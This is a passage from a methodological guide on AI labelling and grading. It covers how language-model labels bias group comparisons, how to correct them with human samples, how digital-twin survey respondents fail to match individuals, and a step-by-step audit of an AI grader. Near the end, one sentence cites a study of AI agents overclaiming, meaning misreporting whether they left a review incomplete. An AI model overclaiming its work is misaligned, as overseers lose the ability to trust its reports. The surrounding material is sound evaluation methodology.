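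Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on 50% of the fragments, and some pairs of labellers disagreed on up to 66%. Disagreement that high on a yes/no question probably means some labellers answered "yes" far more often than others. If so, their errors didn't cancel out overall, and comparing the share of "yes" labels would have revealed part of the problem.

The results of the two reanalyses show that the choice of model can change a study's conclusion. They don't show how often this happens among equally accurate models, because neither reanalysis tested models with equal benchmark scores. All the models tested were open-weight, with about 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and were less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

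*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) gives more direct evidence that errors can differ between groups. ChatGPT's errors in labelling interviews depended on whether the interviewee was a refugee and on the gender of their eldest child. In many cases, regression coefficients for these characteristics based on ChatGPT's labels were very different from those based on expert labels.

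### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied the problem on a much larger scale. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels in statistical significance or direction.

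The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, and the smallest ones in about 50%. With the best models, about 4–5% of the true differences came out statistically significant but in the wrong direction. Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold, where a small change in an estimate can change whether the result is significant.

Labelling accuracy was a weak guide to the risk of wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues' regression explained 15% of the variation in that risk, and accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained part. In one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, but led to wrong conclusions half the time.

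### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Researchers can measure a model's errors on a sample that people have also labelled and use those errors to correct the estimate, much as evaluators correct an AI grader's score. But the correction must allow the errors to differ between groups. In the 1,000-patient example, the overall net error is zero, so correcting for it changes nothing. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one sensitivity (87.5%) and one specificity (91.7%) for everyone widens the false difference from 12 points to about 15.

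Prediction-powered inference and a related method, design-based supervised learning, avoid this by correcting individual labels before running the regression. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the corrected value for each text as

g + (S/π)(Y − g)

where g is the model's label, or a prediction of the human label based on it, and Y is the human label. S is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability of selecting that text for human labelling. If π is 10%, each error in the human sample counts ten times, to represent errors in the texts that nobody checked. On average, the corrected values equal the human labels in every group.

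This works only if researchers select the human sample at random, giving every text a known, nonzero chance of selection. Checking only the texts where models disagree would miss errors that the models share. The human labels must also be correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax this last condition by having an expert decide the correct labels for a random part of the human sample. They use the expert's labels to correct the other human labels, then use those to correct the model's. In their experiments, when the ordinary human labels were informative enough, this reduced the error in the estimates by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

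The main cost of the correction is human labelling. Suppose a much larger collection of notes has the same error rates as the 1,000-patient example. The variance of the errors in each group is 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964, so with m human labels per group the standard error of the corrected difference is √(2 × 0.0964/m). A standard error of 2 percentage points requires about 480 labels per group, or nearly 1,000 in total. Using human labels alone would require 1,200 per group, because the variance of the true labels is 0.24.

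In an earlier evaluation of political science labels, Yang (2025) similarly found that correction needs roughly 600 to 1,000 or more human labels to be worthwhile. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) instead recommends expert labels for 5–10% of the texts, which would be only 250 to 500 in a collection of 5,000. The number of labels is a better guide than the percentage because precision depends mainly on how many errors the sample can reveal.

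Correction can make an estimate less accurate when the human sample is small. Wang and Li tested it on newer models with three collections of texts. In data on protests, Claude Sonnet 5's uncorrected labels gave a typical error of 3.5 points in the estimated differences. Correction with 450 human labels raised the error to 4.3 points, because it added more noise than it removed bias. Using the human labels alone gave a larger error, 5.2 points. For hate speech, correction with 300 human-labelled comments reduced the typical error from 5.5 points to 4.8. A researcher without the full set of human labels can't know in advance whether correction will raise or lower the error.

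The correction is more efficient when it uses the probability that the model assigns to each category, not just the label the model chooses. Wang and Li estimate that this saved about 6–12% of the human labels on two of their three collections at small budgets.

Studies differ on whether correction works better than human labels alone. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) found that both methods usually produced more accurate regression coefficients but became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was better on average, but on one of four datasets it did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size.

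Baumann and colleagues judged the correction methods by the conclusions they led to, and rated them less favourably. Without correction, 30–38% of hypotheses with no true difference produced a significant result. With 100 human labels, the best correction reduced this to about the expected 5%, but the corrections also missed many more real differences. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, less often than with any method that included model labels.

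### When people disagree too

All of these comparisons treat the human label as correct. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) challenge this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They and 13 models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same instructions. In the half of the studies where people agreed more, the models matched one person's label on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, but only 66% when they disagreed. All but the oldest model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

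Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or unclear instructions. When they clarified the instructions for one study, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, and several recent models came close to that new level. The models agreed with the three researchers more than crowd workers did, which is a reason to be cautious about the original labels in the Russian television study.

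The choice of model still matters when notes are ambiguous. If one model labels ambiguous notes as side effects more often for patients on the new drug, it will report a larger difference than a model that doesn't. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed and still found wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases with the best models. They also found no significant relationship between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion.

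Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of choosing a label for texts that remain ambiguous. They calculate the rate twice, first counting every ambiguous text as negative and then counting every one as positive. If 10% of the texts in each of two groups are ambiguous, each group's rate spans 10 percentage points and the difference between the two rates spans 20. Clearer instructions can narrow that range, but correcting the model against one person's labels can't resolve the ambiguity.

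## Simulated survey respondents that match the average but not the person

Language models can also replace the people who answer surveys, as well as those who label the answers. In the most ambitious version, called a digital twin, a model reads one real person's answers to earlier questions and predicts how that person would answer new ones. Researchers could survey a panel of twins in minutes without recruiting the same people again, and start-ups already sell simulated respondents. To test the twins, researchers also ask the real people the new questions. Each simulated respondent is then an item, and the real person's answer is the reference judgement.

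### Nineteen studies of digital twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 preregistered studies on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury sweaters. The 1,784 participants came from a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each participant's earlier answers, then asked it the same new questions they asked the participant. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

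Peng and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculate the correlation across people, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins who do the same.

| Source of the simulated answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
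|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748, but it was almost as accurate when given no information about the person. A correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232.

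The twins also differed from one another less than the people did. Their standard deviation was smaller on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, 1,323 people answered 19 questions about how analytically they think. Their mean score was 3.579 and their twins' was 3.573, but the standard deviation was 0.451 for the people and 0.355 for the twins.

The correlation on this scale was 0.51, far above the average for the 19 studies. Even so, these figures imply limits of agreement of about −0.80 to 0.79, so a twin could easily miss by more than one and a half human standard deviations. The twins' errors had a standard deviation of about 0.41, only 10% smaller than the 0.451 that would result from guessing 3.579 for everyone.

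Peng and colleagues name five distortions, which they found in exploratory analyses:

- **Insufficient individuation:** the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to the real people's.
- **Stereotyping:** they were closer still to the answers of the model that knew only demographic facts.
- **Representation bias:** twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
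- **Ideological bias:** twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- **Hyper-rationality:** people correctly identified what charges such as hotel resort fees were for 52% of the time, and twins 99.9%.

The twins performed weakly partly because the task is hard. People's own answers vary over time. When participants completed one scale twice, about four and a half months apart, their two scores had a correlation of 0.75. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal data plus up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which used none of those answers, did as well as the model did with about 180 people's answers.

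### Shuffling the answers

A panel of digital twins can match a survey's average while predicting each person's answers poorly. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that researchers could randomly reassign the simulated answers among the people without changing the average or the distribution, even though the answers would then contain no information about the individuals.

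Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their twins give exactly the same answers. Now pass each twin's answer to the next person down the list, with the last going to the first. The table compares the result with two other sets of simulated answers:

| | Person's answer | Shuffled twins | Same answer for all | One point too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
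| Ben | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dan | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Eva | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| **Mean** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| **Ratio of spreads** | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The shuffled twins have exactly the right mean and spread, but a correlation of zero. Their accuracy is close to the 0.748 that Peng and colleagues measured. Answering 4 for everyone is more accurate, although it doesn't distinguish Ana from Eva. The twins that are one point too high get the mean wrong but rank everyone perfectly. A small human sample would be enough to estimate and subtract the extra point.

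Shuffling answers keeps a group's average the same only if the answers stay within that group. If Ana and Ben are the only renters, the renters' true average is 2.5, but their shuffled twins average 4. In an experiment, shuffling answers separately within the treatment and control groups changes neither group's average, so the measured effect stays the same.

Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in 12 experiments with GPT-4.1-mini twins from the same panel. They subtracted each condition's average before calculating the correlation between people and their twins, so that the treatment effect couldn't create a correlation. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins, but the correlation was 0.003. The median correlation was 0.028, and the highest, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins'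 average effect had the wrong sign.

These correlations limit how many human participants the twins can replace. With prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for AI graders, twins with a correlation of ρ can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most a fraction ρ². To make up for recruiting 10% too few people, ρ² has to exceed 0.1, which requires a correlation of about 0.32, and none of the 12 experiments reached that level.

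### Accuracy, correlation and spread

Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. Correlation measures whether the twins reproduce the differences between people, and the ratio of standard deviations measures whether the twins vary as much as people do. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) calculated all three for twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They withheld 183 questions for testing and tried 60 setups with three open-weight models.

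Accuracy and correlation often changed separately. Giving the models a person's original questions and answers, instead of a written summary, raised accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points for two of the three models but barely changed the correlation. When the models reasoned before answering, the correlation rose for two of the three, but accuracy hardly changed. The most accurate setup used Gemma 4 and reached 78.8% accuracy with a correlation of 0.50. The setup with the highest correlation, 0.59, used Qwen 3 and was 76.7% accurate.

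With no personal information, Qwen 3 was still 65–66% accurate, because many questions have one very common answer. A realistic spread of answers didn't guarantee good twins either. When the models had only demographic facts, the ratio of the twins' spread to the human spread averaged 0.98, but the correlations were only 0.25 to 0.36.

These correlations are much higher than those of Peng and colleagues. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German panel contains more information that distinguishes one person from another. The test questions were probably also easier to predict. They were a random sample from the same survey as the questions used to build the twins, and many were about work, housing or migration, where one answer often narrows down another. Peng and colleagues instead asked about new experiments and products. The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because almost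 half of the German questions had unordered categories, and Kinzinger and Hartmann scored those answers as either right or wrong.

### Guessing near the average

A narrow spread is what we would expect from a model that is unsure about individuals and guesses near the average. If it can't tell whether someone will answer 2 or 6, answering 4 avoids a large error. More generally, the predictions with the smallest average squared error have a standard deviation of

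r × (standard deviation of people's answers)

where r is their correlation with those answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions vary only a fifth as much as people do. On the analytical-thinking scale, the best standard deviation for predicting individuals would be 0.51 × 0.451, or about 0.23. The twins' 0.355 was too wide for that purpose but too narrow to represent how much people differ.

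Reduced spread is therefore not in itself a fault when researchers want to predict individuals, but it is when they want to know how much people disagree or how many hold extreme views. In a study of targeted advertising by Peng and colleagues, people and twins rated fairness similarly on average, but 63% of twins chose 7 on the nine-point scale, compared with 20% of people. Making a model's answers more random would widen the spread without adding information about individuals.

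Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found that models tend to give the typical answer for someone's profile. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on the country, circumstances and personal values of one real participant in the European Social Survey. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as these respondents. They estimated the typical answer for each profile by regression on the real answers.

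| | Correlation with the typical answer | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| **Real people** | 0.44 | |

If a model's answers contained no information about a person beyond the typical answer for their profile, the correlation between the model's answers and the person's should be roughly the model's correlation with the typical answer multiplied by the person's correlation with it. That product is 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26, for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The observed correlations are only slightly higher, so nearly all of the models' accuracy about individuals could come from the profile.

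Asking the model again recovers little of the missing variation. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for the same profile, the variation between its answers was only 12% as large as the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained.

### The claim of "no association"

Suchecki and Florès also report an earlier finding by Wang (2026) of "no association" between success with individuals and success in aggregate. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* used two small open-weight models to simulate European Social Survey respondents from 30 countries. For each country, Wang measured how well the model's averages on 42 questions tracked the real averages, and how well its simulated answers tracked individuals' real answers.

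Across the 30 countries, these two measures had a correlation of −0.21, with a 90% interval from −0.49 to 0.10. In 232 of the 435 pairs of countries (53%), the country with the higher correlation for averages had the lower correlation for individuals. For example, Switzerland had a correlation of 0.91 for averages and 0.014 for individuals, while Israel had 0.75 and 0.077.

This is good evidence against using a model's accuracy on country averages to choose where to trust its individual predictions. It is weaker evidence that average and individual accuracy are unrelated in general. The highest individual correlation in any country was 0.077, in Israel, so there was almost no individual accuracy for the averages to predict. Wang also used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short demographic profiles, not twins built from hundreds of answers.

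### When a matching average is enough

Many decisions don't depend on who gave which answer. A government may want to know the average support for a policy, or a company may want to choose one advertisement to show everyone. For these purposes, simulated respondents that reliably gave the right average, or the right average treatment effect, would be sufficient even if their answers had zero correlation with those of the individuals they simulate. Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for early exploration, testing draft questionnaires and comparing broad segments of the population.

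Even the averages are often wrong. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' mean differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. They compare this error to the error from surveying about ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't reduce it, because the twins share the model's bias. In the 12 experiments that Wang, Hunt and colleagues examined, the twins' effect had the right sign in seven and was within 25% of the human effect in only two.

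A simpler method may also work better. On a typical question, Wang's simulated country averages differed from the real ones by 18% of the scale's range. Estimates made without a language model, by averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries, differed by only 5.6%.

Newer models may improve the averages without improving predictions for individuals to the same extent. Wang and colleagues tested how well older and newer versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen predict how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. The newer versions came closer to the human averages in all three families, but their correlation with individuals' responses rose in only two. GPT-5.4 was still off by 23 points on average, when the actual overestimates were only 24 to 38 points.

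Evaluators need to check each subgroup separately, because errors can cancel out overall without canceling out within each group, as in the census. When Peng and colleagues asked about government regulation of prices, more conservative respondents were less supportive among both people and twins, but support fell more steeply among the twins. A survey of these twins would exaggerate the political divide even if its overall average were correct.

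A match on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. Peng and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to choose an option when it is the default. Human participants were more likely to choose green energy when it was the default, but the default had no detectable effect on their willingness to donate organs. The twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and no significant effect for green energy. The organ donation question came word for word from a well-known 2003 study, which GPT-4.1 had probably encountered in training, while the energy question had new company names. Researchers who want to use twins for new questions should therefore test them on questions whose results the model can't have seen.

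## How to check an evaluation item by item

To find the errors that an average hides, people need to do item-level reconciliation, which means comparing two sets of judgements item by item and deciding which judgement is wrong where they differ. In a hypothetical example, a company wants a language model to answer customers' questions. It collects the model's responses to 2,000 questions. A second language model grades the responses and passes 1,400 of them, for a score of 70%.

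### 1. State the claim

The company should first write down what it will use the score for, because some uses tolerate cancelling errors and others don't.

| Claim | Does cancellation help? | Error to limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets 70% of responses right | Yes | Net error |
| Model A is better than model B | Yes, within each model | Difference between the two net errors |
| The model gets 80% of long responses right | Only among long responses | Net error on long responses |
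| This response is right | No | Gross error, or the share of passes that are wrong |

A ranking tolerates even a lenient or strict grader, as long as its net error is the same for every model.

One evaluation often has several uses. Here, the company wants to know whether the model gets at least 65% of responses right. It also plans to publish the passed responses in a help centre and have staff rewrite the failed ones, and both plans rely on the verdict for each response.

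### 2. Set the acceptable errors in advance

Earlier tests suggest a score near 70%, so the true pass rate will be at least 65% if the score is no more than five points too high. The company therefore limits the net error to five points. For the help centre, it accepts wrong verdicts on at most 10% of responses. If publishing a mistake is much worse than rewriting a good response, the company should set separate limits for false passes and false fails.

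The company also has to decide whether the whole 95% interval must meet the limit or only the estimate. Requiring the whole interval guards against a poor grader looking good by luck in a small sample. Even if reviewers checked 200 passes and found none wrong, the true rate of wrong passes could be as high as 1.5% (three divided by the sample size approximates this upper limit). The company should fix its limits before it sees any results, as with Bland and Altman's medical instruments.

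### 3. Keep a record of every item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes a shared format that stores the original question separately from the exact text the model received. It also stores the model's settings, its response and every score. To check a grader, the company also needs the grader's version, instructions and explanations, and any labels the company might later use to group the responses.

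Missing settings can make scores impossible to interpret. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, for which evaluators reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because they had used different evaluation software. The project's public database never alters a record after accepting it, and contributors file corrections separately. The company should likewise keep the grader's original verdicts and record corrections separately, because overwriting the mistakes would destroy the evidence of how often the grader made them.

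### 4. Sample both passes and fails

The company randomly samples 200 of the 1,400 passes and 200 of the 600 fails, so each reviewed pass represents seven passes and each reviewed fail represents three. Sampling only passes or only fails would correct errors in only one direction, as happened with the coding benchmarks.

The split between passes and fails can be unequal. With error rates like those in this example, reviewing 250 passes and 150 fails would give a slightly more precise net error, but reviewing equal numbers would give more information about the false fails. The total number of reviews matters more than the split. Reviewing only 50 of each would double the margin of error, and cutting the margin to two points would take about 740 reviews.

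Random selection is essential. Reviewers find errors faster if they check only responses that look suspicious, but they can't scale up what they find.

### 5. Judge the responses blind

Two reviewers independently judge each of the 400 responses without seeing the grader's verdict or explanation. The company mixes passes and fails so that the reviewers can't infer the grader's verdict from the order.

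Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when reviewers see a model's verdicts. In a preregistered experiment, 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. People who saw suggestions adopted many of them and were more confident, but they weren't faster. When the researchers used the resulting labels as the reference, the model's measured performance rose significantly. People failed about as many comprehension checks with suggestions as without them, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the effect.

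This kind of influence could hide the problem in the company's evaluation. If reviewers accepted half of the grader's mistakes in each direction, the measured gross error would fall by half, and the measured net error would stay near zero, so the average would not reveal the problem.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, is a good example of an item-by-item check. The researchers fixed the design and analysis before collecting any human scores. Two people then scored 50 pairs of texts, each working in a separate random order, and the researchers never used these scores to adjust the AI graders. The two people agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.75. Their agreement with the AI graders was lower, by 0.25 for Claude and 0.42 for GLM-4.7.

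### 6. Settle disagreements and classify the causes

When the company's two reviewers disagree, a third decides, also without seeing the grader's verdict. The reviewers conclude that 20 of the 200 passes are wrong and 46 of the 200 fails are right. That scales up to 20 × 7 = 140 false passes and 46 × 3 = 138 false fails:

| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 1,260 | 140 | 1,400 |
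| **Grader: fail** | 138 | 462 | 600 |
| **Total** | 1,398 | 602 | 2,000 |

The net error is (140 − 138)/2,000, or +0.1 points, and the gross error is (140 + 138)/2,000, or 13.9%. The margin of error is the same for both:

1.96 × √(0.7² × 0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.3² × 0.23 × 0.77/200) = 3.4 points

Here 0.7 and 0.3 are the shares of responses that passed and failed, and 0.10 and 0.23 are the error rates among them. (For these 2,000 responses alone the margin is nearer 3 points, because the reviewers have already read a third of the fails.)

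The net error is between −3.3 and +3.5 points, within the five-point limit. The gross error is between 10.5% and 17.3%, above the 10% limit. The company can therefore trust the 70% score but shouldn't let the grader choose which responses to publish.

Without the scaling, the 20 false passes and 46 false fails in the 400 reviews would give a net error of −6.5 points. That figure is wrong because fails make up half of the sample but only 30% of the responses.

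The corrected score also depends on using both halves of the sample:

| Correction | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Passes only | 70.0 − 7.0 | 63.0% |
| Fails only | 70.0 + 6.9 | 76.9% |
| Both | 70.0 − 7.0 + 6.9 | 69.9% |

If the company had checked only the passes, it would have rejected a model that meets its 65% requirement. This correction applies only to the sampled responses. To correct another model's score, the company would need to use the Rogan–Gladen correction with error rates that hold for both models.

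**Reviewers should also recheck the cases where they agree with the grader.** Rechecking only the disagreements, which medical researchers call discrepant resolution, can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so it can only make the grader look better. AlGhamdi's review of exam marks had this flaw. An appendix to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the US regulator's advice to test makers, describes the problems with discrepant resolution.

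Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommend also retesting some of the cases on which the two methods agree. In the example, the reviewers and the grader agree on 180 passes. Suppose an expert rechecks 50 of these and finds one that should have failed. That one error represents 3.6 of the 180, or about 25 of the 1,400 passes, and would add 1.3 points to both the net and the gross error.

**Causes.** The company then sorts the 66 errors by cause:

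| Cause | False passes in sample | False fails in sample | Scaled to all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader misapplied sound instructions | 13 | 27 | 91 and 81 |
| Instructions or model answer were wrong | 5 | 13 | 35 and 39 |
| Either verdict was defensible | 2 | 6 | 14 and 18 |
| **Total** | **20** | **46** | **140 and 138** |

Depending on the cause, the company can rewrite the grader's prompt, correct the instructions and model answers, or report the ambiguous responses separately.

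A repair can make the overall score less accurate even when it corrects individual verdicts. If a new prompt stopped the grader from wrongly failing those 81 responses but changed nothing else, the gross error would fall from 13.9% to about 9.9%, but the net error would rise from 0.1 to about 4.2 points. The company should therefore measure both errors again after every repair.

### How far to trust the reviewers

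Reviewers make mistakes too, and their mistakes usually make the grader seem less accurate. If a single reviewer had judged each response, with a 5% chance of error whatever the grader decided, the measured gross error would have been about 17.5% instead of 13.9%, and the measured net error would have been +2.1 points instead of +0.1.

Two reviewers with this error rate would disagree on 9.5% of responses, or about 38 of the 400. If a third, equally good reviewer settled those cases, the final verdict would be wrong less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that the reviewers err independently, but all three can misjudge an ambiguous response.

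On some tasks, raters normally disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings of software. In one set, six people rated 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on their code changes) on a five-point scale for how well they explained the reason for the change. All six gave the same score to only 21% of the messages, and their scores differed by two or more points on half of them.

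On that disputed half, GPT-4 agreed with the median human score more than people agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 versus 0.40). This comparison favored GPT-4, because a median is steadier than one person's score and so easier to agree with. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

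Even with a fair baseline, comparisons on disputed items have a selection effect. Items count as disputed because these particular people disagreed on them, which lowers human agreement but not the grader's. In a set of code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 on disputed items. He et al. then put one of the human raters in the grader's place and used the other two to decide which items were disputed. The human "grader" led by 0.39 to 0.48, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence of better judgement. Overall, even newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 usually agreed less with the median than a person did.

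He and colleagues recommend reporting disputed items separately and keeping people in charge of them. In the example, either verdict was defensible for 8 of the 66 errors. Without those eight, the gross error is 12.3%, with an interval from about 9% to 15.5%. The grader may then meet the 10% limit, so the company should report the gross error both with and without the disputed items.

### Looking for faults outside the sample

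Some of the errors came from faulty instructions or model answers, and the company will want to find the rest of these faults. It could have two teams search all 2,000 items independently. Suppose one team finds 40 faulty items and the other finds 50, with 25 in common. Dual-system estimation, the method behind the census estimates, gives a total of

40 × 50 / 25 = 80

Together, the teams found 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different faults. The estimated total is 80, so both teams missed about 15. With so few faults, that estimate is uncertain by about 13 in either direction.

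The estimate will be too low if the teams have the same blind spots. The following numbers, for example, would produce exactly the same counts:

| | Faults | Found by team A | Found by team B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obvious** | 50 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| **Subtle** | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **150** | **40** | **50** | **25** |

The true total is 150, but the estimate is 80, even though the teams work independently within each row. Faults that are easy for one team to find are also easy for the other, which inflates the overlap. Two audits that use similar language models are especially likely to share blind spots. If the teams instead look for different kinds of fault, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

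Evaluators with results from many models can also look for faulty items without reading every one. Stronger models should pass a sound item more often than weaker models do. If stronger models fail an item more often, its answer key may be wrong.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's total score captures everything the test reveals about its ability. The chance of passing each item then rises with ability, so results on any two items should be positively correlated. They flagged the items that correlated least, on average, with the others, and experts reviewed 50 of these in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where this method worked best, 84% of the reviewed items were faulty. One question asked for the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

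Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more detailed model of how results depend on ability. They write the probability that a model of ability θ gives the keyed answer as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the chance of matching the key by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model will match the key. They fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. With d at 0, the curve falls as ability rises. If that version fits better, the item is suspect.

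Land and Bikel tested 114 models on seven benchmarks with about 21,000 items. Of the items they flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after weighing those of several other models, so the figures partly measure agreement between language models. Simply ranking items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the answer key did nearly as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 mislabelled.

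These methods can't replace the random sample. An item that every model passes has no pattern to analyse, so the methods find wrong keys and overly strict grading more easily than lenient grading. Land and Bikel had to leave out 8% of items because every generative model gave the same answer. Models with similar training can also make the same mistakes, so Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. A sound item can also have a negative correlation if it tests a different skill from the rest. The methods in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) also don't check for items that are unfair only to particular groups.

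The company should therefore use flagged items to repair the evaluation and the random sample to estimate its error. Adding flagged items to the sample would make the grader look worse than it is.

### 7. Measure repeat variation

Some wrong verdicts might change if the grader ran again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four AI graders judge the same responses ten times each at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word and should make its output repeatable. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed 4.9% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13%.

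Most of these changes cancelled out in the rankings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the same models stayed in the top positions in all ten runs. With the two Claude Sonnet graders, the top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for each grader. All four graders ran on one company's cloud service, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

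The average can also hide unstable items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two graders at a temperature of 1 changed about 14% of their verdicts on average, but one changed 56% on a single reasoning task.

You can also use repeat runs to bound how much of the gross error could be due to chance. Suppose two runs of the company's grader disagree on 3% of responses. Taking the majority verdict over many runs would then remove at most 3 of the 13.9 points of gross error, so at least 10.9 points come from mistakes the grader makes consistently. To see why, let m be the probability that the grader gives its less common verdict on a response. A majority vote changes the expected error on that response by at most m. Two runs disagree on it with probability 2m(1 − m), which is at least m because m is never more than one half.

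*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify whether AI agents had admitted to leaving a review incomplete. It repeated each of the 774 judgements eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Drawing one of the eight verdicts at random for each case changed the main rates by less than one percentage point.

A consistent grader can still be wrong. Of the 15 graders in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent between runs on the MT-Bench benchmark. But swapping the order of the two responses it was comparing changed its verdict on 18.9% of items, more than for any other grader.

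The company should also have its reviewers assess some responses again a few weeks later, without telling them they are repeats, because people can be inconsistent too, as METR found with its software maintainers. To check whether the model would answer equally well another time, the company needs to separately collect repeated responses from the model to the same questions.

### 8. Break the results down by group

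The company suspects that its grader favours long responses, so it separates the errors by length. After scaling up and rounding, the sample gives:

| | Long | Short | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responses** | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| **Grader's pass rate** | 80.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| **False passes** | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| **False fails** | 20 | 118 | 138 |
| **Net error (points)** | +12.5 | −8.2 | +0.1 |
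| **Gross error** | 17.5% | 11.5% | 13.9% |
| **Corrected pass rate** | 67.5% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

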